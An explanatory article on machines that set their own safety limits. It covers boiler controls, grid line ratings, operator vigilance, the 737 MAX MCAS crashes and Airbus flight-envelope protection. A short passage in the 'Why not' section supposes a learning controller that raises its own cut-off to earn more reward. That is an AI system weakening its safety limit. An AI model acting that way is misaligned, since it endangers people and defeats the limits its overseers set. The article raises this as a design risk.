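# Human override and independent monitoring of autonomous systems' self-set safety limits

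## Safety limits, independent monitors and human override

A safety limit is a value, such as a speed, a pressure or an angle, that a machine must not pass. Traditionally, engineers calculated these limits before a machine entered service and fixed them in hardware or software that the machine could not change. Some machines now calculate their limits from moment to moment, adjust them from experience or learn them outright. Whether they should is an open question in aviation, chemical processing, nuclear power and factory machinery. The answer depends heavily on two older safeguards: separate devices that monitor a machine and can intervene, and people who can override it.

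### The parts of the problem in a boiler room

An ordinary hot-water boiler has a controller and a separate safety limit. The controller, the part that runs the machine from moment to moment, is a thermostat that fires the burner when the water cools and cuts the fuel at a chosen operating temperature. Wisconsin's heating-boiler code also requires every automatically fired boiler to have a high-limit control, which cuts the fuel before the water can exceed the boiler's marked maximum temperature. *High and Operating Temperature Limit Switch*, a guidance sheet from the state's safety department (DSPS), gives 200 °F as the usual setting and warns of danger above 212 °F, the boiling point of water at sea level.

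Here the safety limit is 200 °F. The safety margin is the distance between normal operation and the point where harm begins. If the owner runs the boiler at 180 °F and harm begins at 212 °F, the margin is 32 degrees. The limit is within that margin, 12 degrees below the point where harm begins.

The high-limit control is an independent monitor, a separate device or program that checks a controller and can act without it. Cutting the fuel is a safety function, an action intended to prevent harm. Engineers call an automatic shutdown at a safety limit a trip. Authority is how far and how often a controller or monitor may move the machine. The high-limit control has very little authority because it can only stop the fire.

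Human override is a person's power to stop, correct or replace what the machine is doing. The Wisconsin code recommends a shutdown switch just outside each boiler-room door, so that nobody has to enter the room to reach one.

More complicated machines need monitors that do more than cut off fuel. Run-time assurance lets an unverified controller act under a verified monitor that can replace it with a safe fallback. For spacecraft, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes both a simple switch between controllers and a filter that alters the controller's commands as little as the safety constraints allow. Some of these safeguards intervene when there is no real danger. Such nuisance activations reduce output and give people a reason to want the safeguard switched off.

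### Four degrees of self-setting

A self-set limit is one that the machine itself calculates, adjusts or learns while in use. Machines do this to very different degrees.

A boiler does not set its own safety limit. The Wisconsin code requires manufacturers to build the high-limit control so that nobody can set it above the maximum. For commercial water heaters, the New Jersey Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Pre-Inspection Checklist for Potable Hot Water Boilers* gives a maximum of 210 °F. An owner may choose a lower setting.

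At the next degree, the machine calculates its limit at each moment by a formula that people have approved. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, give the example of a driverless car that must keep enough distance to react if the car in front suddenly brakes. No single distance suits every speed, so the car has to work it out. In a simple version of the calculation, the smallest safe gap is

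gap = v·t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2a)

where v is the car's own speed, t its reaction time, b the braking it can count on, u the speed of the car ahead and a the hardest braking that car might manage. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the reaction time is one second, b is 6 metres per second squared and a is 8. The gap comes to about 49 metres. At half the speed it is about 20. The formula stays put and only its inputs move, but the assumptions inside it carry a lot of weight. If worn brakes deliver 5 instead of 6, the car needs about 64 metres at the higher speed and will be keeping 15 too few. Hawkins and colleagues accordingly require developers to validate such assumptions and document them in the safety case.

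A machine may also tune a limit within bounds that people fixed beforehand. In the driving simulations of *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program predicts the safety cost of each possible action, using measures such as time to collision, and blocks any action whose cost exceeds a threshold τ. The threshold follows the rule

τ = τ₀ − λ·max(0, ρ − 1)

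Here τ₀ is the nominal threshold, λ sets how strongly the rule reacts, and ρ rises above 1 when the program predicts that the controller cannot adapt adequately to changing conditions. The subtracted term is never negative, so the program can make the threshold stricter than τ₀ but never looser.

Designers can also define limits by action instead of by number. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management*, a 2026 paper, uses past data to set how confident an AI agent must be before it acts alone. However confident it is, the agent is not allowed to operate emergency stops or high-voltage contactors, or to alter firmware that affects safety functions.

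At the far end, the machine may change its limit freely. A boiler could raise its own cut-off from 200 °F to 205 °F and then to 215 °F because nothing had gone wrong so far. European machinery law restricts this kind of freedom, as a later section explains. The degrees are not sharply separated. A bound so loose that the machine never reaches it has the same effect as no bound, and a formula is no longer fixed if the machine learns its coefficients.

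### Why let a machine set its own limit

The best-documented argument comes from the electricity grid. Current heats a power line and makes it sag, which can cause fires and shocks, so every line has a rating that limits how much it may carry. Utilities have often calculated ratings once a year or once a season, assuming conditions like those of a hot summer day. In Order No. 881 of 2021, FERC, the US federal energy regulator, objected that the air is nearly always cooler than that. For many hours of the year, lines could therefore carry more than their ratings allowed, and customers paid for the resulting congestion. The order requires ratings that follow the forecast air temperature.

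According to the Idaho National Laboratory report *Variable Transmission Line Ratings* (Gentle, Alam and colleagues, 2024), temperature-adjusted ratings give up to 15 percent more capacity on average than fixed ones, and ratings that also track wind and other local conditions can add up to 16 percent more. After the utility PPL Electric installed sensors for such ratings on one congested Pennsylvania line, congestion costs fell by about $64 million from one winter to the next, though differences in weather and demand may explain part of the drop.

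FERC objects that a fixed rating sometimes wastes capacity and sometimes overstates what the line can safely carry. A limit that assumes one set of conditions can be too low or too high when conditions change. Hawkins and colleagues describe an autonomous passenger shuttle whose long-range sensors fail. Its normal top speed is then too high and should drop to one that its short-range sensors can support.

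Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, add that safety cases have long relied on a driver or pilot to notice when a machine has left the conditions it was designed for. Without that person, the machine has to enforce its own operating limits. This is a good argument for machines that recognise their circumstances, but a weaker one for machines that choose their limits, since engineers can set the shuttle's reduced speed years before any sensor fails.

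### Why not

When a machine derives its limit from its own data, one error can corrupt both the action and the limit that should have stopped it. Temperature-adjusted ratings for power lines, for example, typically treat wind as constant, although wind cools a line more than anything else does. On a cold, still night, the formula raises the rating because of the cold but doesn't account for the lack of wind. Gentle and colleagues report that such ratings can overstate the true capacity 22 percent of the time in summer and 27 percent in winter. They also warn that an attacker could make a sensor read colder than the real air and so cause an overload. A false temperature reading can also mislead the operator of a line with a fixed rating, but it can't change the rating itself.

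Gentle and colleagues note that utilities may have to readjust the automatic relays that protect a line once its rating rises and varies. If a monitor has to be adjusted to match a changing limit, errors in the limit can carry over to the monitor.

The other objection is that a system may have an incentive to weaken its own limits. Suppose a learning controller is rewarded for every unit of heat it produces and can raise its own cut-off temperature. Each degree it adds brings it closer to danger but earns slightly more reward every day. An accident may happen only once in many years, if at all, and until then all the controller's experience will indicate that a thinner safety margin is fine. Unless the reward penalizes accidents in proportion to their harm, shrinking the margin is the better policy for maximizing reward.

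Economists call a human version of this moral hazard. People take undue risks when somebody else will bear the losses. In *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, a 2020 NASA paper they call speculative, Morris, Maddalon and Miner apply the idea to the owners of autonomous machines and to bystanders who come to trust them. Extending it to the learning program is an analogy, but the analogy holds if the program's reward leaves out the loss, even if the program has no selfish motive. Insurers answer moral hazard with deductibles, so that the risk-taker pays a share of the loss. The equivalent for a machine would be a penalty for accidents, but designers would have to set the size of that penalty correctly for an event they may never have observed.

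These objections do not apply equally to the four degrees. An approved formula earns no reward, so the incentive problem affects it only through the people who choose it. Its main weakness is bad inputs. A machine allowed to rewrite its own limit is exposed to both problems. Even a perfectly calculated limit has a drawback. The old worst-case assumptions left spare capacity on most days, and Gentle and colleagues point out that a grid running closer to its design limits has less room to absorb an outage.

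### What makes a monitor independent

If the boiler's two controls shared one thermometer and it stuck at 170 °F, the thermostat would keep the burner on and the high-limit control would not shut it off. Wisconsin DSPS therefore requires each limit control to have its own sensing element and its own switch. The separate switch matters as much as the separate sensor, because if a shared switch jammed closed, neither control could shut off the burner.

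Shared software or designers can cause the same problem less visibly. Two copies of a program running on separate computers will make the same mistake when they receive the same data. Two different programs can also share a mistake if their teams worked from the same faulty specification. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using separate teams, or separate specifications for each component, but concede that real diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software. A single fault or event that defeats several protections at once is called a common-cause failure. The section on the Buncefield tank overflow explains how engineers calculate its likelihood.

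How much separation a monitor needs remains a matter of judgement. Hawkins and colleagues want the monitor to be independent of the components it checks, but allow it to use the same inputs. The boiler rule is stricter. A monitor with shared inputs can catch a bad decision based on good data, but it can't protect against bad data. A second thermometer costs little, but a second full set of sensors for a car is expensive, so the looser rule may be the affordable one for cars. When a system sets its own limits, even a monitor with its own sensor, processor and programmers still depends on the controller if it gets the limit from the controller.

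Wisconsin DSPS also does not accept energy-saving supervisory controls as either the operating control or the high-limit control, so the device that saves fuel does not determine when the water is too hot.

Separation also makes testing possible. The National Board, a US organisation for boiler inspectors, describes a test in which the inspector disables the normal control, or sets it higher than the high limit, and checks whether the high-limit control still works.

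### Override in both directions

Some of the boiler's protections override a person's choices, although people usually picture override as a person pressing a stop button. Nobody can set the high limit above the maximum, however cold the building is. The Wisconsin code also forbids fitting a shutoff valve between the boiler and its safety relief valve, the spring-loaded valve that releases excess pressure. This rules out the simplest bypass, where "bypass" means deliberately disabling a safety function, usually for a limited time.

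A manual reset combines automatic shutdown with human control over restarting. North Carolina Boiler Safety Bureau's *High Limit Controls* (2005) requires one, so the control can shut off the burner even when someone wants heat, and the burner stays off until a person comes and resets the control. Wisconsin DSPS describes controls that let the burner restart automatically once the water cools, unless the owner buys a version with a reset button. With automatic restart, a boiler could trip repeatedly without anyone knowing.

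It is easy to accept giving both a person and a machine the power to stop a boiler, because a boiler with no fire is safe. The worst result of a mistaken stop is usually a cold building. An aircraft can't safely stop in flight, so designers must decide in advance whether the pilot or the automatic system keeps control when they disagree.

### Bainbridge's argument about the human backstop

Designers who distrust self-set limits often fall back on human supervision. The classic objection comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about process plants. She observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong.

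Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may control it like a novice, overcorrecting and making it oscillate around its target. But an emergency requires more skill than usual, because something is already wrong with the process.

Someone who takes over in an emergency also lacks knowledge of the system's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

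Even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also considered tolerances that change during a production run, a case close to self-set limits. She argued that showing the operator the current tolerance on a screen does not help much, because nobody keeps watching a screen that is almost never wrong. If the computer can generate the correct values, it should also do the monitoring.

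She recommended giving operators regular hands-on control or simulator practice, not removing them from the control room. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

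Later experiments largely support her view about taking over from automation. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half the students, the software highlighted aircraft that might conflict and left the decision to them. For the other half, it moved the aircraft itself. Both versions handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. Students using the more automated version were slower to resolve those six.

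The participants were not professional controllers, and their software failed in one conflict out of five, far more often than anyone would tolerate in real use. By Bainbridge's reasoning, people would be even less ready for rarer failures. The result also fits an earlier meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. According to Griffiths and colleagues' summary of it, as automation increases, routine performance improves and workload falls, but situational awareness and performance after a failure get worse. Some studies have found exceptions.

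## The Boeing 737 MAX and its automatic trim function

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor led an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might act without cause and relied on the pilots to correct it, which is the kind of arrangement Bainbridge distrusted.

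### What MCAS was for

An airliner's tail has a small horizontal wing, called the stabiliser, with a hinged surface called the elevator along its rear edge. Pilots move the elevator by pushing or pulling the control column. For longer-lasting corrections, they trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser until the aircraft holds its attitude with no force on the column. A badly trimmed stabiliser can overpower the elevator even when the pilots pull as hard as they can.

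The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they sit higher and farther forward. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in a few conditions, such as an approach to a stall (when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift). The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) restored the required feel by tilting the stabiliser nose-down, so a pilot who was pulling back had to pull harder. Airliners do not normally fly in these conditions, so a correctly working MCAS would seldom have acted.

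### One reading and a repeating command

MCAS could act only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted. When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, exceeded a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS tilted the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees in slow flight and less in fast flight. When the angle fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. Either pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, whereas pilots cannot exceed the Airbus flight limits described in the next section.

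MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and did not compare its reading with the other's. The function reset whenever a pilot used the trim switch. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS issued a new command if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. Each command moved the stabiliser by a further increment, whatever its current position.

MCAS could move the stabiliser only a limited amount per command, but repeated commands could move it to the end of its travel. For example, if a sensor stuck at a high reading in slow flight and the pilot trimmed back one degree after each command, each round would leave the stabiliser 1.5 degrees further out of trim, and after three rounds it would be 4.5 degrees out.

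MCAS calculated its limit by a rule that people had approved, like the driverless car that works out its following distance. It did not learn and could not change its own formulas. But it applied the rule to one unchecked input, so a single wrong value could cause it both to treat the aircraft as in danger and to miscalculate how far to move the tail.

### How Boeing rated the hazard

Boeing first developed MCAS for flight at medium speeds and later extended it to low speeds, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. MCAS needed more authority at low speeds because the stabiliser is less effective there and has to move further to have the same effect. After Boeing revised the function in March 2016, pilots evaluated it again in a simulator, and Boeing did not change the hazard rating.

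That rating was "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It meant Boeing expected an unintended activation to be rare and to cause no more than reduced control or a heavier workload. These ratings determine how much protection designers must build in.

Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the control column growing heavier, and would promptly trim the aircraft back. If the movement continued, it expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and carry out a memorised procedure. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would take "immediate action", and Boeing made the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models. Because Boeing expected pilots to correct the system promptly, it gave the hazard a lower rating, and the system therefore had to meet less strict requirements.

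Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator. The stabiliser moved at the same rate and for the same duration as it would under an MCAS command, but the test did not include the sensor failure that might cause such a command. A false angle-of-attack reading has many other effects. It sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and makes the captain's speed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The simulator pilots therefore had one problem to diagnose, while the accident crews had several at once, all from the same sensor. This was a common-cause failure because the faulty sensor corrupted both MCAS and the captain's instruments, and so also affected the pilots who were supposed to be the safeguard.

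An alert that the two sensors disagreed might have helped. Boeing intended the alert to be standard on every MAX, but the FAA found that it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

### The same fault on two Lion Air flights

Shortly before the crash, the Lion Air aircraft received a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. Nobody detected the error. On the flight the day before the crash, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker ran from take-off to landing.

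Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back, and the cycle repeated several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor with its two cutout switches. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected the motor again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by turning the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight.

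After landing, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light for another system. Indonesia's investigators, the KNKT, found the written defect entry incomplete (*Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia*, 2019), and the fault went unrepaired.

A different crew flew the aircraft the next day with the same false reading. They trimmed back after the first two MCAS commands and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. KNKT describes MCAS as an undisclosed system, so the crew had little reason to connect the flaps with the trim commands. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each command until the last few, which they only partly reversed. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

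These pilots did much of what Boeing had expected. They kept retrimming for minutes, but they did not diagnose a runaway stabiliser and cut off its motor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway, but MCAS stopped and started, and each press of the trim switch seemed to fix the problem. The FAA later broadened the checklist's description of a runaway to include movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions, whether or not it is continuous.

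The FAA was partly reassured by the flight of the day before. It concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could diagnose the failure and handle it with existing procedures. This was weak evidence about the average crew, because only two crews had faced the fault by then and one of them had died. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. It also told Boeing to address the software. Until Boeing did so, safety still depended on pilots following a checklist, though they were now better informed about the fault.

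### Ethiopian 302 and the trim wheel

Four months later the fault appeared on a third flight. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigators (EAIB), gives the timing of the events to the second.

Shortly after take-off the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor's never exceeded about 15. The captain's stick shaker started. He engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, but the false reading had also corrupted the autopilot's minimum speed, so it lowered the nose to gain speed the aircraft did not need. The autopilot disconnected after 32 seconds. By then the flaps were retracting, and MCAS could act once they were fully up.

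Times in the table start from that moment. Stabiliser positions are in units of roughly one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. Before MCAS acted, the stabiliser was at 4.6.

| Seconds | Event | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 14 | The captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 22 | MCAS acts again; the captain interrupts it and trims nose-up for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
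| 38 | The crew cuts off the trim motor | 2.3 |
| 43 | MCAS issues a third command, with no effect | 2.3 |
| 109 | The first officer tries the trim wheel by hand | 2.3 |
| 191 | With the motor back on, the crew makes two short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 201 | MCAS acts for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 224 | The recording ends | |

The crew took 38 seconds to reach the cutout switches. During that time the stick shaker was active, a voice warning was repeating "don't sink", and the pilots were asking air traffic control for a different heading. Their response was far from "immediate", but it wasn't obviously slow for two people sorting out an unfamiliar fault under several alarms. The first officer, who had 361 total flying hours, twice suggested the cutout switches.

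The switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, because both worked through the same motor. The captain had reversed the second MCAS command but most of the first remained, so using the switches left the stabiliser well short of where it needed to be. To hold the nose up, the crew had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes. They would not have had to do this if a switch had disabled MCAS and left the electric trim working.

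The only remaining way to move the stabiliser was the manual trim wheel, which was hard to turn. Air presses harder on the tail as an aircraft flies faster, and this one was accelerating with its engines still near take-off thrust. Pulling the column back also adds to the load on the stabiliser through the elevator, and the pilots could not easily stop pulling because the nose dropped when they did.

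Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* gives Boeing's calculation that turning the trim wheel at 340 knots took a force of 42 to 53 pounds. Correcting the trim would have taken about 40 turns. The true force may have been higher, because the right-hand instruments, which the faulty sensor had not corrupted, showed 360 to 375 knots at around that time. FlightGlobal reports that when investigators reproduced the situation in a simulator, the pilots could not move the wheel by hand above 220 knots. On flight 302, the first officer reported within about five seconds that turning the wheel by hand was not working.

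The captain eventually said "put them up", and the recorder picked up a click that sounded like the cutout switches. With the motor back on, the crew briefly trimmed the nose up twice and released the trim switch. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. The aircraft was diving at 500 knots when the recording ended.

### How much the crews' actions count

The Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. Their report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs that no pilot had commanded, resulting from the false sensor reading. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was at fault but objected that the report neglected the crew's role. When EAIB left the American comments out of its final report, the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing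 them itself.

The BEA, the French investigation agency, made the most specific criticisms of the crew. According to AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023), the BEA said the stall-warning procedure called for the pilots to disconnect the autopilot and the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust. The pilots lowered the nose as required, but left the autothrottle engaged and kept trying to engage the autopilot. Later they used too little electric trim and did not reduce thrust when the speed became excessive. According to FlightGlobal, the BEA argued that the stick shaker had already put the crew under stress that impaired their decisions before MCAS acted.

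The criticism about thrust is well founded. The false reading had interrupted the commands to the autothrottle without an explicit alert, which may explain why the pilots did not notice at first. But an overspeed warning then sounded for more than two minutes, and although both pilots remarked on the speed, neither pulled the thrust levers back far enough to reduce it. Lower speed would have made both the column and the wheel easier to move. The point about electric trim also has merit. MCAS could not act while a pilot held the trim switch, so a longer press before the cutout, or after the motor came back on, would have moved the stabiliser closer to its correct position.

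Reconnecting the motor is harder to judge. It went against the directive issued after the Lion Air crash, but the pilots had been pulling hard on the control column for minutes, the trim wheel would not turn, and the motor was the only other way to trim. According to FlightGlobal, the Ethiopian investigators thought the crew were probably looking for another way to relieve the force. The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight had also switched the motor back on, and that flight landed safely.

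Pilot training is also in dispute. The Ethiopian captain had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX, and his records list his training on the differences from the older 737 as computer-based. Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, and found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction of the system.

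Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the Ethiopian investigation concluded that pilot performance played an even greater role than design. Different pilot actions might well have saved flight 302, and the first Lion Air crew to face the fault landed safely. But the other two crews in these investigations did not, and the NTSB found that none of the three responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed. Even if the pilots of flight 302 made serious mistakes, a safety case is poor if it depends on pilots avoiding such mistakes under those conditions.

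### The redesign

Authorities around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA cleared it to return in November 2020, after Boeing had rewritten much of the trim software.

MCAS now reads both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and by as much as 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so the check would have detected both failures. A much tighter threshold would disable MCAS when nothing was wrong, because the sensors sit on opposite sides of the fuselage and normally disagree a little.

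With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't identify which reading is false. It can respond by switching MCAS off because the aircraft can fly and land safely without it, as FAA flight tests confirmed.

If the electronics detect a broken circuit in one sensor, MCAS uses the other alone instead of comparing the two. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because MCAS could then make only one command.

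The other large change is that MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold, and cannot act again until the angle has fallen well below it. When the pilots trim, the command pauses but does not reset. To limit the total movement, the software also compares the stabiliser's position with its position when MCAS first acted, and disables MCAS before the difference becomes too great for the pilots to counter with the column alone.

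Boeing also added a monitor between the two flight control computers. Each computer checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation and blocks them if the two disagree for a total of one second. Both computers use the same sensor data for this check, so only the comparison between the sensors can reveal a faulty sensor.

The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safety should not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. It did not try to settle how many seconds a pilot needs. To check the new design, four airline crews each flew at least four of seven failure scenarios in a simulator, including one in which a sensor vane broke off during take-off. Four crews are too few to reveal uncommon errors, but the new design gives pilots fewer chances to make mistakes.

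The redesigned aircraft kept the manual trim wheel. The FAA required new tests of the force needed to turn it, and found that force acceptable up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed. This finding is hard to reconcile with the Ethiopian simulations unless the test conditions differed. The FAA was assessing the redesigned aircraft, in which MCAS can no longer move the stabiliser so far out of trim. The revised checklists now include a note that slowing down makes the wheel easier to turn.

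### The change in US law

In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to require a system safety assessment for each significant change to an existing aircraft design, and to make manufacturers update the assessment when they change the design again. The assessments must consider realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers must also give the FAA details of any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

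The rule on updating alone would not have prevented what happened with MCAS, because Boeing re-evaluated the hazard in 2016 and gave it the same rating. The requirement for realistic response times addresses the error more directly, but someone has to establish what is realistic. A joint study by the FAA and industry in 2002 found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design. In 2019 the NTSB thought better methods probably existed, but noted that manufacturers did not commonly use them and certification did not require them. It recommended that the FAA develop such methods and write them into its rules.

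## Airbus flight limits that pilots cannot exceed

Pilots could interrupt MCAS, but on the Airbus A320 and later Airbus airliners, computers calculate limits that pilots cannot exceed in normal operation, however hard they push or pull the stick. This is called flight-envelope protection, the envelope being the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft flies safely. In two of the three incidents below, false sensor readings triggered this protection when the aircraft did not need it. In the third, the suspected cause is the software of a flight-control computer.

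### How the limits work

These aircraft are fly-by-wire, meaning that most of the pilots' controls have no mechanical link to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. The pilot moves a small sidestick, and computers calculate how far each surface should move and send electrical signals to hydraulic actuators. The computers follow rules called control laws. ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the Australian investigators' report on the first incident, describes three. Normal law limits the angle of attack, structural load, pitch and bank angles, and speed. Certain failures switch the system to alternate law, which drops some of these protections, including the one for high angle of attack. Further failures switch it to direct law, in which the surfaces follow the stick without any protections.

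The high angle-of-attack protection, which prevents stalls, matters most here. The German accident investigation agency, BFU (2015), describes its two thresholds, AlphaProt and AlphaMax. Once the protection is active, each stick position corresponds to a particular angle of attack. If the pilot releases the stick, the computers return the aircraft to AlphaProt, and if the pilot pulls it fully back, they take the aircraft to AlphaMax. No stick position corresponds to a higher angle, so the pilot cannot use the stick to exceed AlphaMax.

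Both thresholds are self-set limits that follow an approved formula. The computers recalculate them in flight, partly from the Mach number (the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The limits fall as the Mach number rises, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle when it flies faster.

Airbus guards against a faulty computer by building each flight control computer with two channels. The command channel calculates a movement and sends it to the actuators. The monitoring channel makes its own calculation. If the two results differ too much, it removes that computer from control and another computer takes over. But as with the MAX's two computers, a false reading that both channels use will not make their results differ.

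The sensors therefore need a separate check. The aircraft in the first two incidents each had three angle-of-attack sensors, and each sensor fed its own air-data unit. The flight control computers compared the three readings and disregarded one that differed too much from the others. This method, called voting, can identify the false reading, which the two-sensor check in the redesigned MCAS cannot do. It works as long as only one sensor is wrong and the computers detect the error in time.

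### Hard limits and soft limits

Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777, have soft limits, which a pilot can exceed by applying enough force. The control column grows heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall, and the control wheel resists a steep bank.

The best argument for Airbus's hard limits is that a pilot who sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers will hold the highest angle of attack they calculate to be safe. With a soft limit, the pilot has to find that angle by feel, and may hit the hill by pulling too little or stall the aircraft by pulling too much.

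Hard limits also protect crews who have not noticed that they are in danger. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes an Air France A321 that lost speed on its approach to Paris in July 2012 without the pilots noticing. The high angle of attack protection activated, and the incident ended without damage. A control column that suddenly became harder to pull might also have alerted the crew, so the incident is stronger evidence for having a protection than for making it impossible to override.

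The argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. Regulators require an airliner's structure to survive one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. A hard load limit stops pilots from using that margin even to avoid a collision, when damaging the wing might be the sensible choice. Soft limits also let pilots act immediately if false data from a failed sensor makes the computers resist a safe manoeuvre, whereas an Airbus pilot may first have to find a way to remove the limit.

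### Qantas 72 and the filter

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. At 12:40:26 local time, one of its three air-data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, among its normal readings. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. The crew received stall and overspeed warnings, although the aircraft was flying neither too slowly nor too fast.

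The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably combined the value of one measurement with the label of another. For example, it might send an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. The unit marked its data on the aircraft's attitude as invalid, but sent the false angles of attack as valid.

Airbus had designed a filter for such errors. In normal operation the computers used the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either differed significantly from the other two readings, the computers ignored the live data for 1.2 seconds and used a value stored in memory. A single short spike ended within that time and did no harm. But if another spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers were returning to live data, the filter could let it through.

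A filter that always used the middle of the three readings would have ignored both spikes, because the other two sensors were working normally. It would not have helped in the Lufthansa incident described below, where two sensors were wrong together.

The false angle reached the flight control calculations at 12:42:27, and the computers pushed the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The aircraft descended 690 feet in 23 seconds before it began returning to its cruising altitude. A second, weaker pitch-down followed at 12:45:08. The captain's stick again had no effect at first, and the aircraft lost another 400 feet.

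At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

Three seconds after the second pitch-down began, the control system switched to alternate law because of the faults it had registered in its computers. That removed the high angle-of-attack protection, and the aircraft did not pitch down again. The pilots had not chosen the switch; they thought they were in direct law and could not know that the danger had passed. Fault messages scrolled up the screen faster than they could deal with them, and the false stall and overspeed warnings continued. At the suggestion of the airline's maintenance staff, they switched off one of the flight control computers, but the warnings did not stop. They landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

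The ATSB found no other case of this flaw affecting an aircraft's path in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. It classed the effect as "hazardous" but not "catastrophic", and at that rate the flaw met the certification requirement for a hazardous failure. But nobody could have estimated the flaw's probability before it hurt people, because Airbus's peer reviews, safety assessment, simulations and tests in 1991 and 1992 had all missed it. Airbus has since redesigned the filter.

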